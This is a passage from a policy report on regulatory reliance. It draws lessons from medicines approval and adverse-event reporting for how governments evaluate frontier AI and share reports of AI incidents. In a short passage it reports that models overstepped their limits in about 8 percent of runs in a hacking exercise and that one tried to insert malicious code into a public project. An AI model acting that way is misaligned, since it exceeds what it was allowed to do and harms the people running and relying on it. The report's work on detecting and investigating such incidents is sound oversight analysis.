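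A ministry comparing two suppliers needs to know how much people use each model, though the IC does not. Suppose Model A has 60 reports of leaked records and Model B has 20. If agencies gave A 30 million tasks and B 2 million, A had 2 reports per million tasks and B had 10. Developers know the usage figures and may regard them as commercial secrets, but they could provide them in broad bands. A band of 20 to 40 million tasks for A would be precise enough for this comparison.

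Reports of near-misses would make the database useful sooner, because they are presumably more common than serious harm. At the tax authority, a near-miss would be an officer noticing another taxpayer's address in a draft before sending it. Schwab and colleagues cite work by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither California's law nor the EU's requires near-miss reports or counts related incidents together when each is too small to report on its own. The American guidance covers near-misses but is voluntary.

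Many failures will go unreported because nobody notices them. A patient usually notices a rash, but a taxpayer whose file went to a stranger may never find out. The summary on Swissmedic's site describes software that searches hospital discharge summaries for side effects doctors have not reported. Agencies could search their AI logs similarly, and they have an advantage over hospitals because the logs record what the model did.

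Finding a trusted host may be the hardest requirement. A full report explains what failed and when the company knew, and Hoefer points out that this would be as useful for suing the company as for preventing the next incident. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. A host would have to keep such reports confidential without letting companies use that confidentiality to hide failures from the people they harmed. A foundation like the UMC, in a country without a leading developer, would be easier to trust than an American agency or an industry group. The Paris signatories have so far promised only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

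NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal notification of an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge. The current duties provide for formal notification. VigiBase turns millions of notifications into the continuing exchange that a country with few incidents of its own needs.

### Counting and investigating

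Statistical detection suits failures that are fairly common, easy to recognise and spread over many users, such as wrong medicine doses, invented tax rules or leaked records. Suppose a pooled AI database has 50,000 reports, of which 4,000 concern one model and 500 describe leaked records. The expected number of leak reports for that model is 40. If there are 90, the IC is about 1.2, the lower end of the interval is about 0.8, and somebody should read the reports. They might find that 70 of the 90 came from customers of one software firm that had given the model access to every file. That firm's product would then need fixing, but a ministry that used the same model with tighter limits could keep using it.

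The method would be harder to apply to AI reports than to drug reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 8,485 drugs in VigiBase and three other databases, whereas a few frontier models could account for most AI reports. If 60 percent of all reports concerned one model, its IC for leaked records could not exceed about 0.7, even if every leak involved it, because the model's own reports would make up most of the baseline. Analysts could compare versions of that model instead, but each version may be in use for only weeks and collect few reports.

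Incidents can also occur in clusters. One faulty update might cause the same failure in 5,000 offices on the same morning. A duplicate filter designed for reports about patients could merge these into a single report, while counting all 5,000 would make other incidents hard to see. It would be better to record one event and the number of offices it affected.

Reports of deliberate attacks are harder to interpret. If more people reported broken safeguards, the safeguards might have got worse, or criminals might have become more interested in the model. Some slow harms would not appear in reports at all. If a model made tax officers slightly more likely to audit people with foreign names, no individual taxpayer could tell, and the authority would have to compare audit rates itself.

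A single severe loss of control needs an investigation, even though the formula would not flag it, because one report cannot raise the lower end of the interval above zero. Medicines regulators have acted on a single incident before. In London in March 2006, six healthy volunteers became critically ill within hours of receiving an experimental antibody called TGN1412. Investigators found no contamination or dosing error and concluded that the drug's own action was the likely cause. Regulators then asked for more cautious starting doses and longer gaps between volunteers in first trials.

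GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near-misses, and rules on what data AI developers must preserve for them. It says the voluntary investigations of this year's incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, produced concrete lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions.

Testers know how many runs they made, so they can calculate how often incidents occur as well as investigate single ones. In the British institute's hacking exercise, models overstepped in about 8 percent of runs. If institutes pooled such rates, they could see whether newer models overstepped more often under similar conditions. The attempt to insert malicious code into a public project would have deserved an investigation even if it had happened only once in 10,000 runs.

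To prepare for an investigation, the tax ministry could use its contract to require the supplier to keep complete logs for a year, monitor for unauthorised actions and warn the ministry within 24 hours of finding a serious failure of the same model anywhere. The ministry should also keep its own copy of the logs, because after a breach the supplier would have a stake in what they showed.

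## What reliance has done to approval times and decision quality

Reports of side effects could help show whether medicines approved through reliance turn out worse than those that had a full review, but most studies of reliance measure only how many days an approval took. The most detailed study comes from South Africa.

### South Africa's backlog

SAHPRA inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications when it opened in 2018. Danks and colleagues compared applications from this backlog that had an abridged review, based on foreign reports, with others that SAHPRA reviewed in full. The table gives median calendar days. For generics, the quality review includes the bioequivalence study.

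| Part reviewed | Route | Applications | Days with SAHPRA | Days with the company | Total days |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New medicines, quality | Abridged | 43 | 91 | 34 | 125 |
| New medicines, quality | Full | 29 | 179 | 105 | 284 |
| New medicines, clinical | Abridged | 50 | 176 | 55 | 230 |
| New medicines, clinical | Full | 27 | 258 | 71 | 329 |
| Generics, quality | Abridged | 81 | 97 | 26 | 122 |
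| Generics, quality | Full | 72 | 191 | 81 | 272 |

SAHPRA roughly halved its own time on the quality data. But the median time from application to authorisation was only 28 percent shorter for new medicines that had an abridged review of both parts (446 days) than for those that had two full reviews (619 days).

SAHPRA saved 88 days on the quality data, which is only 14 percent of 619 days. This saving may not have brought authorisation forward much, because SAHPRA reviews the parts of an application in parallel and the clinical review takes longer. A company whose quality data passed on day 125 still had to wait for the clinical reviewers, who needed 230 days even with foreign reports. A committee that met irregularly also had to endorse every clinical decision.

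The remaining steps, such as waiting for an assessor, checking the factory and completing the registration, seem to have taken roughly 290 days on the full route and 216 on the abridged one. These figures are approximate because medians for separate steps do not add up exactly. Some of the difference may come from relying on foreign factory inspections. SAHPRA needs about six months to complete its own inspection, but only two or three hours to check the paperwork from a foreign one.

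*Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* (Moeti, Litedu and Joubert, 2023) shows that waits for an assessor can keep registration slow even when the review itself is much faster. The study covers generics that SAHPRA reviewed without foreign reports. In the backlog project's ordinary full review, 129 applications took a median of 591 days to reach registration. SAHPRA then tried a redesigned review on 63 others, giving assessors similar applications in batches, holding weekly meetings to check their reports, and setting companies shorter deadlines. The quality unit's median time fell from 501 days to 68, but registration still took 511 days because applications waited a median of 431 days before an assessor got them.

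The fall from 501 days to 68 probably overstates how much the redesign shortened the review. The 68 days cannot include the 431-day wait, but the 501 days seem to include the 278-day wait under the earlier process, since otherwise the steps would add up to far more than 591 days. Without that wait, the earlier review took about 223 days, so the redesign cut it by about 70 percent. This is still a larger reduction than Danks and colleagues found for generics with foreign reports. Better organisation could therefore explain some of the gains that regulators attribute to reliance.

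### The WHO's procedure and national figures

WHO (2017) counted 215 registrations of prequalified medicines under its collaborative procedure between 2013 and May 2017. The median time was 79 days, including the company's time. Registration takes longer for medicines approved by trusted national regulators. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) gives medians of 110 working days in 2021, 76 in 2022, 131 in 2023, 121 in 2024 and 111 (about five calendar months) in 2025. Roldão Santos attributes the longer times to the products being more innovative than the generics in the WHO's other procedures. Most regulators estimated that the procedure saved them 180 days.

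The procedure can be quick. Zambia approved lenacapavir, the long-acting HIV injection, in 12 working days, and Zimbabwe approved it in 18. Conditions were unusually good because the EMA, the WHO and the manufacturer had started planning in 2024, and experts from both countries had taken part in the European review. Nine other countries on the same list had no approval date in November 2025, but their applications were at most a few weeks old.

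Regulators also tend to approve prequalified generics faster than other generics. In *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries*, Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2021) collected average approval times from six southern African regulators. These are the 2020 figures, excluding South Africa, which gave an average approval time for prequalified generics but reported approving none.

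| Country | Generics, days | Prequalified generics, days | Prequalified generics approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mozambique | 398 | 118 | 9 |
| Namibia | 158 | 131 | 1 |
| Tanzania | 202 | 83 | 7 |
| Zambia | 214 | 53 | 28 |
| Zimbabwe | 696 | 137 | 7 |

Elsewhere, abridged reviews have sometimes taken longer than full ones. *Comparison of the review models and regulatory timelines of seven countries* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 Sierra Leone took an average of 53 days for an abridged review of a generic and 150 for a full review, while Ghana took 116 days for an abridged review and 56 for a full one. *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities* (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar contrast in East Africa. In 2023, Uganda took 43 days to verify a generic already assessed elsewhere and 284 for a full review.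 In 2022, Tanzania took 93 days for an abridged review of a generic and 61 for a full one. Tanzania requires approval by at least two reference countries and no refusal anywhere else, which may take time to check. Ghana may have had to wait for foreign reports.

Some of these national figures may not be measurements. In both 2020 and 2021, Rwanda reported 270 days for generics and 90 days for prequalified generics, exactly matching its official targets. For 2022, it reported 1,035 and 484 days.

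### Regional opinions that stalled

A regional review adds a step before the national decision, so it saves time only if the national regulators then act quickly. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) reports that ZAZIBONA, the southern African scheme, had considered 289 products by October 2019. The median time to a recommendation was 5 months in 2014, 9 months in each of the next three years, 18 months in 2018 and 9 months in 2019. These figures leave out the time national regulators took before and after the joint assessment. Some of them sent the joint questions to companies late or not at all. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* reports that the median was 12 months by December 2021.

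In East Africa, the joint assessment took a median of 372 days between 2012 and 2020, of which companies used 170 to answer questions (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020, *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*, cited in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*). The median had fallen to 240 days by 2019. National registration then took from 60 to more than 900 days, depending on the country, so a company could wait about three and a half years in all. After roughly ten years, the scheme had reviewed about 202 products and recommended 107, and all five authorities with available figures took far longer than the 116-day target for the national step (*Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*).

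The industry article also reports a survey of 12 drug companies. Most companies that answered about Tanzania said it registered recommended products on time, but none said so of Kenya. Many companies concluded that applying directly to national regulators was quicker. In West Africa, a third of those that answered had received the regional recommendation on schedule, but few companies had used that scheme. The survey is small and reflects the industry's view, though the companies' complaint about national delays matches the regulators' own records.

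### How many applications use reliance

*Needs‐driven talent and competency development for the next generation of regulatory scientists* (Semete‐Makokotlela, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2020 Ghana used reliance for 25 of 958 applications (2.6 percent) and Zimbabwe for 22 of 191 (about 12 percent). South Africa used it for 149 of 359 current applications (about 42 percent) and for 86 of 178 in the backlog project.

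These shares limit how much reliance can speed up a whole system. If reliance saved 100 days on each of Ghana's 25 applications, the average across all 958 would fall by less than three days, unless assessors used the time saved to speed up the rest.

The main obstacle in South Africa was getting foreign regulators' reports. Over the whole backlog project, only 20 to 30 percent of applications qualified for an abridged review. Companies gave SAHPRA more than 130 letters allowing it to request reports directly from foreign regulators, but it received fewer than five reports that way. Reports were hardest to get for generics, which make up most of the applications in nearly all these countries.

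No later study seems to repeat the 2020 breakdown, but there is some newer evidence. According to Roldão Santos, total registrations under the WHO procedure for medicines approved by trusted regulators rose from 36 by 2020 to 243 by October 2025, which is still an average of fewer than four for each of the 65 participating countries. In East Africa, five of the seven authorities that Ngum and colleagues surveyed in 2022 kept no separate record of joint applications, so they could not easily have calculated what share of applications were joint.

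### How much of the saving comes from reliance

SAHPRA did not assign applications to the two routes at random. An application qualified for abridged review only if it came with full foreign reports, so a strong regulator had already questioned the company and approved the product. The company had probably corrected the application's weak points by then. One South African assessor said the quality of the documents depended on whether the applicant was "well known, well established, and well capitalized". Such a company might also have got through a full review faster than average.

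The time companies spent answering questions gives some idea of how large this effect could be. Abridged review of the quality data for new medicines was 159 days shorter than full review, and 71 of those days came from companies spending less time on answers. Part of this reduction is due to reliance itself, because assessors who have read a foreign report ask fewer questions, and only a full review sends questions back to the maker of the active ingredient. The rest may reflect better-prepared companies. The medians do not show how much each contributed.

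The choice of reviewers and applications may also have affected the results. Danks and colleagues included only assessors who were willing to work on the backlog, and they left out applications that companies withdrew. If companies withdrew more often under one route, comparing only the finished reviews would be misleading.

Other evidence is weaker still. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* reports that regulators in a recent pilot approved a new use of a cancer drug an average of three months sooner than expected, a 38 percent reduction. But that result depends partly on how pessimistic the expectations were. *Reliance into Action* reports that 95 percent of the companies surveyed named faster approval as a benefit, but this figure reflects the companies' perceptions rather than measured approval times.

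Most of these studies also start counting when the company applies in the relying country, although patients have usually been waiting much longer. Medicines and vaccines that the WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012 typically took four to seven years to get from the first application anywhere to registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries (*Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*). Saving 173 days at the end of such a process is worthwhile, but getting companies to apply sooner could save more time.

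A lottery would give a clearer answer. SAHPRA could take 100 applications that all came with full foreign reports and choose 50 at random for a full review. All 100 would wait in the same queue, and SAHPRA would measure approval times from the day each company applied. Because a full review would delay some products, the lottery should probably include only medicines for which patients already have good alternatives.

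### Whether the decisions were as good

None of the timing studies compares withdrawals, safety warnings or missed local problems after approval between medicines that had an abridged review and those that had a full one. Danks and colleagues came closest by comparing South African leaflets with foreign ones, but they did not test whether the added restrictions protected anyone. The assessors they surveyed thought the foreign reports helped them make good decisions, but had an obvious interest in thinking so.

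ZAZIBONA's record shows at least that joint reviewers turn products down. Of the 203 products it had finished with by October 2019, 56 percent got a positive recommendation and 20 percent a negative one, and companies withdrew the other 24 percent. Judging whether these decisions were good would require finding out how the rejected products performed in countries that accepted them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a second full review seldom changes the basic decision. In 2020, Kashoki and colleagues compared FDA and EMA decisions on 107 applications for new medicines and found that the agencies agreed more than 90 percent of the time. A small regulator that relied on either agency would therefore usually have reached the same decision as the other agency. But both agencies can be wrong when they agree, and the comparison did not cover conditions in tropical countries or cheap generics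 from factories with uneven standards.

Counting withdrawals would not settle the question either. If the EMA withdraws a drug because it damages the liver, South Africa will probably withdraw it too, whichever route it used to approve the drug. The failures that matter most for judging reliance are those a full local review would have prevented, such as a tablet that breaks down in a hot warehouse. A regulator could look for them by buying samples from pharmacies and testing equal numbers from each approval route.

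Comparing products from the two review routes this way would require many samples. Suppose 2 percent of fully reviewed products failed the test and 4 percent of those with an abridged review did. The regulator would have to test about 1,100 products from each route to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, far more than the South African study included. Several countries would have to pool their results. Reliance probably speeds up many approvals, but its effect on the quality of decisions will remain largely unknown until they do.

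### What an AI trial should measure

No published trial seems to have tested whether relying on other countries' AI evaluations improves a government's decisions. The following design is extrapolated from the weaknesses of the medicines studies.

A trial of reliance for frontier AI should measure how often the foreign report changed a decision, how many hazards the reviewers caught, how often the report falsely reassured them, and how much staff time it saved. Approval time should not be the main measure, because people in most countries can already use a frontier model, and a quicker decision by a ministry does not bring it to them sooner.

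Several governments could jointly choose 50 proposed uses of AI, such as drafting replies to tax letters or summarising patients' notes. The organisers would build a test version of each and plant four hazards in it. Two would be of a kind that the foreign institute's report covers, such as a known way of getting round the safeguards. The other two would arise only locally, such as a mistranslated legal term or a database that gives the model access to too many files. Two teams would review each use, and one of them, chosen by lottery, would get the report. If ministries chose when to use foreign reports, they would probably do so for simple products from well-known suppliers, and the trial would have the same flaw as the South African study.

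The results might look like this:

| Planted hazards | Found without the report | Found with the report |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 covered by the report | 40 | 90 |
| 100 local ones | 60 | 40 |
| All 200 | 100 | 130 |

The teams with the report found 30 percent more hazards overall but missed 20 more of the local ones, perhaps because a good foreign result made them less careful. This false reassurance would not show up in the total, and a pilot with only 20 local hazards could easily fail to detect it.

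Finding a hazard is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Before the trial, the organisers should write down which uses a well-informed ministry would allow, restrict or refuse. If the two teams disagreed on 15 of the 50 uses, and the team with the reports was right on 11 of those, the reports would have helped on balance. Refusing a harmless use should also count as an error, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

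The medicines studies count calendar days, which are a poor measure of how much work reliance saves. An application can wait in a queue for 431 days without an assessor working on it. The AI teams should therefore record their working hours, including the time spent obtaining the report and confirming that it covers the right version of the model. Suppose a review took 100 hours without the report and 70 with it, including 20 hours spent checking the version. A supplier that provided a reliable record of its versions could then save the ministry up to 20 more hours.

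At about 100 hours a review, 100 reviews would take up to 10,000 hours, nearly as much as Singapore's regulator spent preparing for its WHO evaluation, but ten governments could share the work. Planted hazards also test reviewers only on problems the organisers thought of. The governments should therefore spend at least six months following each use they actually allow and count the failures. Refused uses would produce no failures to count, so the governments could run some of those systems on old letters or records, without internet access, to see whether the refusals were justified.

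## Whether reliance builds or weakens national capacity

A foreign report might make a review team less careful on a single case, and years of relying on such reports could change how much the team knows. Supporters of reliance expect it to strengthen small regulators, while critics expect the opposite.

Supporters argue that a regulator with few assessors should not have them repeat the EMA's review of trial data. Relying on the EMA frees its staff to monitor side effects, sample medicines on sale and oversee local factories, which WHO counts among the tasks that other authorities cannot do for it. Staff also learn from full assessment reports, which show how experienced reviewers dealt with problems such as a doubtful impurity or a high dropout rate. In joint sessions, staff practise on real dossiers alongside more skilled colleagues.

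Critics reply that assessors who only check whether a product is the same as the one approved abroad will lose the ability to evaluate clinical trials. The regulator will earn less if it charges less for abridged reviews, and a finance minister may ask why the country pays assessors at all when Europe publishes its conclusions for free. Eventually nobody at the agency could tell a good foreign review from a careless one, and the country would be responsible for decisions that its own officials did not understand.

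### Whether reliance frees staff for other work

East Africa provides some evidence that reliance frees assessors for other work. The region's joint reviews were originally meant for medicines against HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and similar diseases. Most of these could go through WHO prequalification, so the scheme's steering committee left them to the WHO's collaborative procedure and invited applications for products such as cancer and blood-pressure medicines instead. Mashingia and colleagues report that of 49 joint applications between 2015 and 2017, 16 percent were for cancer and 24 percent for cardiovascular disease. Reliance let the assessors turn to drugs that the WHO would not review for them. But they were still reviewing medicines, and no study seems to have counted how many assessors moved to inspecting pharmacies and factories.

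Many agencies had hardly any staff to reassign. Semete‐Makokotlela and colleagues cite a 2010 survey of 11 southern African countries. Most had filled no evaluator posts, while South Africa had filled 36 of 63. Agency heads said in 2020 that little had changed. If reliance halved the review work of South Sudan's four assessors, it would free the equivalent of two people.

The same staffing figures weaken the critics' case. Agencies that are short of assessors often send dossiers to university academics, who fit the reviews around teaching and research and have no time to train the agency's staff. In such an agency, reliance replaces reviews that contractors would do or that would sit in a backlog, so there is less in-house skill to lose.

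Reliance can reduce a regulator's fee income as well as its workload. Suppose a regulator receives 200 applications a year. A full review takes 100 hours and costs the company $3,000, while an abridged review takes 40 hours and costs $1,500. If 80 applications switch to abridged review, the regulator saves 4,800 hours, about the annual hours of three assessors, but loses $120,000 of its $600,000 income. It can send those three people to inspect pharmacies only if somebody else pays them. Charging the full fee for both routes would prevent the loss, but companies would have less reason to choose reliance. An annual fee for every medicine on the market would be better because it would pay for monitoring directly.

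Britain's recent history shows how much a regulator's capacity can depend on fee income. Before Brexit, the MHRA did a large share of the EMA's reviews and earned fees for them. It lost that work, planned to cut roughly a fifth of its staff, and by 2023 had a serious backlog of clinical trial applications. Reliance did not cause this and, if anything, the shared European system had supported a larger staff than British applications alone could pay for. No study seems to document a government cutting its regulator's budget because the regulator relied on others, although such a cut would be hard to distinguish from ordinary austerity.

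### What assessors learn from joint work

The WHO's prequalification sessions in Copenhagen are probably the best training of this kind. Every two months, assessors from national regulators join WHO staff to work through applications. An assessor from Uganda might read a bioequivalence study and draft the report, which a more experienced colleague then checks against the same data. The Ugandan assessor learns within days what the draft missed, which wouldn't happen if they only read a foreign regulator's finished report.

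According to Ngum and colleagues, Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya and Rwanda have all sent assessors, and Ugandan inspectors have held longer WHO fellowships. In the same survey, all seven East African agencies named training as a benefit of their own regional reviews, and some said they had employed no assessors before those reviews began. In *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*, six of 12 people interviewed about the African schemes said that joint sessions could train staff very effectively. West African regulators also sent staff to one another's agencies for two weeks to a month, partly so that French- and English-speaking assessors would learn to trust each other's work.

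These are the opinions of people who ran or attended the sessions, and the survey also found reasons to expect less benefit. The East African assessors shared little with each other after a session ended, and their agencies did not count the work as part of their jobs. The weakest agencies mostly process companies' answers to questions, and an assessor who handles only answers may never learn to find the problems that prompted the questions.

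Regulators often cannot learn from full reports because they cannot get them. In a survey reported in *Reliance into Action*, 54 percent of companies named unredacted reports as a hurdle, and 41 percent thought reliance built regulators' capacity.

Training also helps an agency only while the trained staff stay. Many African agencies hire graduates, spend years training them and lose them to drug companies just as they become useful. An agency that trains three assessors a year will have 12 if each stays for four productive years, but only six if each leaves after two.

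### Which came first

When Semete‐Makokotlela and colleagues wrote in 2021, Ghana and Tanzania had the only African regulators at the WHO's maturity level 3. Both agencies used some reliance, but they are weak evidence that reliance builds capacity. Ghana had reviewed 96 percent of its 2020 applications in full, so relying on foreign drug reviews can hardly explain its level. Both agencies also raised their own income and spent part of it on training, and that money may have made them strong with or without reliance.

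Elsewhere, limited capacity seems to have led to reliance. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* found that 13 of 20 regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean accepted other regulators' decisions, mostly because they lacked the resources for a full appraisal. Greater reliance among weak regulators would therefore not be evidence that reliance had weakened them.

Countries in the same scheme have also fared differently. Three of the four East African countries that sent assessors to Copenhagen were still below level 3 in 2021. Rwanda reached it in December 2024. South Sudan took part in the same regional reviews, yet *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* recorded none of five quality measures there, such as internal audits or a system for tracking applications. Joint work was evidently not enough by itself. The maturity level is also not a good measure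 of what assessors learned, because one weak function, such as laboratory testing, can keep the whole agency at a lower level.

*Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* credits training programmes, regional centres and donor-funded assistance together with measurable improvements across Africa, so the contribution of each is unknown. *Capacity building in medicines development and regulation in Africa* says the field still needs validated tools to measure whether training works and whether its effects last. Zimbabwe's regulator, which reached level 3 in 2024, checks what each course achieved. It also places staff with WHO prequalification and the German regulator, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. A stronger test would give the same dossier, with planted errors, to assessors before and after a year of joint sessions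 and to colleagues still waiting for a place.

The evidence that unused skills fade is stronger outside medicines regulation. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before it was introduced. The study was observational, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from judging a trial. Still, the decline came within months, so a regulator should not assume that an assessor who last reviewed a trial six years ago can still do it well.

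### The WHO's answer

The WHO accepts part of the critics' argument in its guidance on reliance. A country that relies on others still needs a capable regulator, and should adopt reliance to gain capacity and efficiency, not to spend as little as possible. The regulator must keep its funding, senior staff to judge foreign findings, and specialists for the tasks it cannot delegate. *Expanding global access to essential medicines* adds that agencies have to develop skill in regulating through reliance, and that a country that makes medicines at home needs to be able to oversee manufacturing.

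This is sound advice, but it leaves out how a regulator can stay able to judge reviews it no longer carries out. One way would be to keep doing a few full reviews. A regulator with 40 eligible applications a year could choose two at random, have its assessors review them before opening the foreign reports, and then compare the findings. The assessors would stay in practice, and the regulator would find out what they had missed and perhaps what the foreign reviewers had missed. At 60 extra hours each, the two reviews would take 120 hours a year, while reliance would save 2,280 hours on the other 38.

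### The least a relying state needs for AI

A state that has never tested an AI model has no testing skills to lose, so at first the greater danger is that it never builds any. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's 2026 brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 people who assess AI in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They described shortages of money, computing power and trained staff, who often move abroad for better pay. India initially set aside about $2 million for work on trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, compared with $36.5 million for the Canadian institute in 2025.

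Reliance could save such countries much general testing. A Stanford University project that tested 30 models paid $38,001 for access to the closed ones and used about 19,500 hours of processor time on the open ones. Repeating this in every country would be wasteful. But a widely used test for social bias covers race, gender and age and leaves out caste, so Indian researchers had to build their own version. They checked the questions by hand, hired people to judge whether the questions suited India, translated them into seven languages, had human translators correct the results and devised new measures. A foreign institute is unlikely to do all this for India.

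No source seems to define the minimum competence a state needs to rely on foreign AI evaluations. If the WHO's advice on medicines is extended to AI, the state would need to read an evaluation report, notice what the testers left out, run small checks of its own and record the reasons for its decisions.

To read an evaluation report, an official mostly needs to know what to look for. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. A reader can check a report against the same list to find gaps. In the institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a confidence interval from 74 to 89 percent, so if an official paid more for a rival that scored 87, the difference in scores might be due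 to chance.

To find what the testers left out, the tax ministry should describe its own use before it opens the report, then compare the two. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* says tests should fit the setting in which people will use a system and reflect how they really use it. For the ministry, the comparison might look like this:

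| The ministry's use | What the report covers | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in two local languages | English only | Tests both languages itself |
| Scanned, handwritten letters | Typed messages | Tests with scans |
| Access to taxpayers' files | A model without tools | Tests with invented files |
| Officers who check 60 drafts a day | No human users | Plants mistakes and counts how many officers catch |
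| Skilled attackers | Three weeks of expert attacks | Relies on the report until a set date |

The French institute, INESIA, has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to AISI's summary, once evaluators know which decision their work will inform, they should start with light tests and test further only where the results give them a reason to. The ministry could begin with 50 old letters in each language. If the model drafted 46 correct replies in one language and 37 in the other, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the ministry should spend most of its remaining effort on the weaker language.

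Light tests are much worse at finding rare failures. If the model revealed another person's file once in every 100 letters, a test of 50 letters would have a 61 percent chance of missing the problem. The French advice therefore works best for common mistakes. Where a single failure would do serious damage, the ministry should run the larger test even if the light test finds nothing.

Dias lists several free testing tools, including the British institute's Inspect, though using them requires some programming. People who know the language and the subject are just as important. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others to write more than 1,000 test prompts on hate speech and sex crimes. Where testing is too difficult, Dias suggests that countries check organisations' practices and assessors' expertise as a baseline.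 The ministry could ask how the supplier controls access to taxpayers' data, but even with good answers it would not know whether the model interprets the letters correctly.

INESIA also wants evaluators to state the limits of their work. The ministry's record could be two pages long and list the report and model version, what nobody had tested, the results of the local checks, who accepted the remaining risk, and what would reverse the decision. Such a record helps most when staff leave, because their successors can see why the ministry allowed the model to draft replies but not to change files.

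Perhaps five permanent staff could do all this for a small government: two programmers, a statistician, a security specialist and someone who understands procurement law. They would borrow tax officers or nurses for each test. Short courses for officials would not replace the permanent staff. AI Safety Asia, a training organisation, has run two-day and four-day programmes for Indonesian officials. That is long enough to learn what to ask a supplier, but not to learn how to find a fault in a test.

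### Learning from tests abroad

Assessors from Kampala can learn in Copenhagen because the WHO lets them work on the actual dossiers. AI institutes would find it harder to admit visitors to their most sensitive tests. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes would benefit from sharing some kinds of information with the evaluation network, but should withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Canadian institute would let trusted governments, such as members of the network, see more than the public. Kenya might qualify as a member, but most developing countries do not belong to the network.

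Visitors could still learn a great deal from models that are already public. A technician on a three-month placement could write tasks, run them on an open-weight model, read the logs and work out why an agent failed, which are the skills the ministry needs at home. The technician would miss tests of unreleased models and tests of weapons knowledge, but a small state would probably leave those to others anyway. Missing elicitation on the newest models would be a greater loss, because the methods go out of date quickly.

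The host should let visitors run tests, not just translate prompts or mark answers. Otherwise the visitors would be in the same position as the East African agencies that process companies' replies. Institutes could also use old evaluations as exercises. Trainees would get the logs from a retired model, with a few errors planted in the scoring, and decide whether the evaluation's conclusion was right. This would need no access to a secret model, and trainees who missed the errors would learn this before they had to judge a real report.
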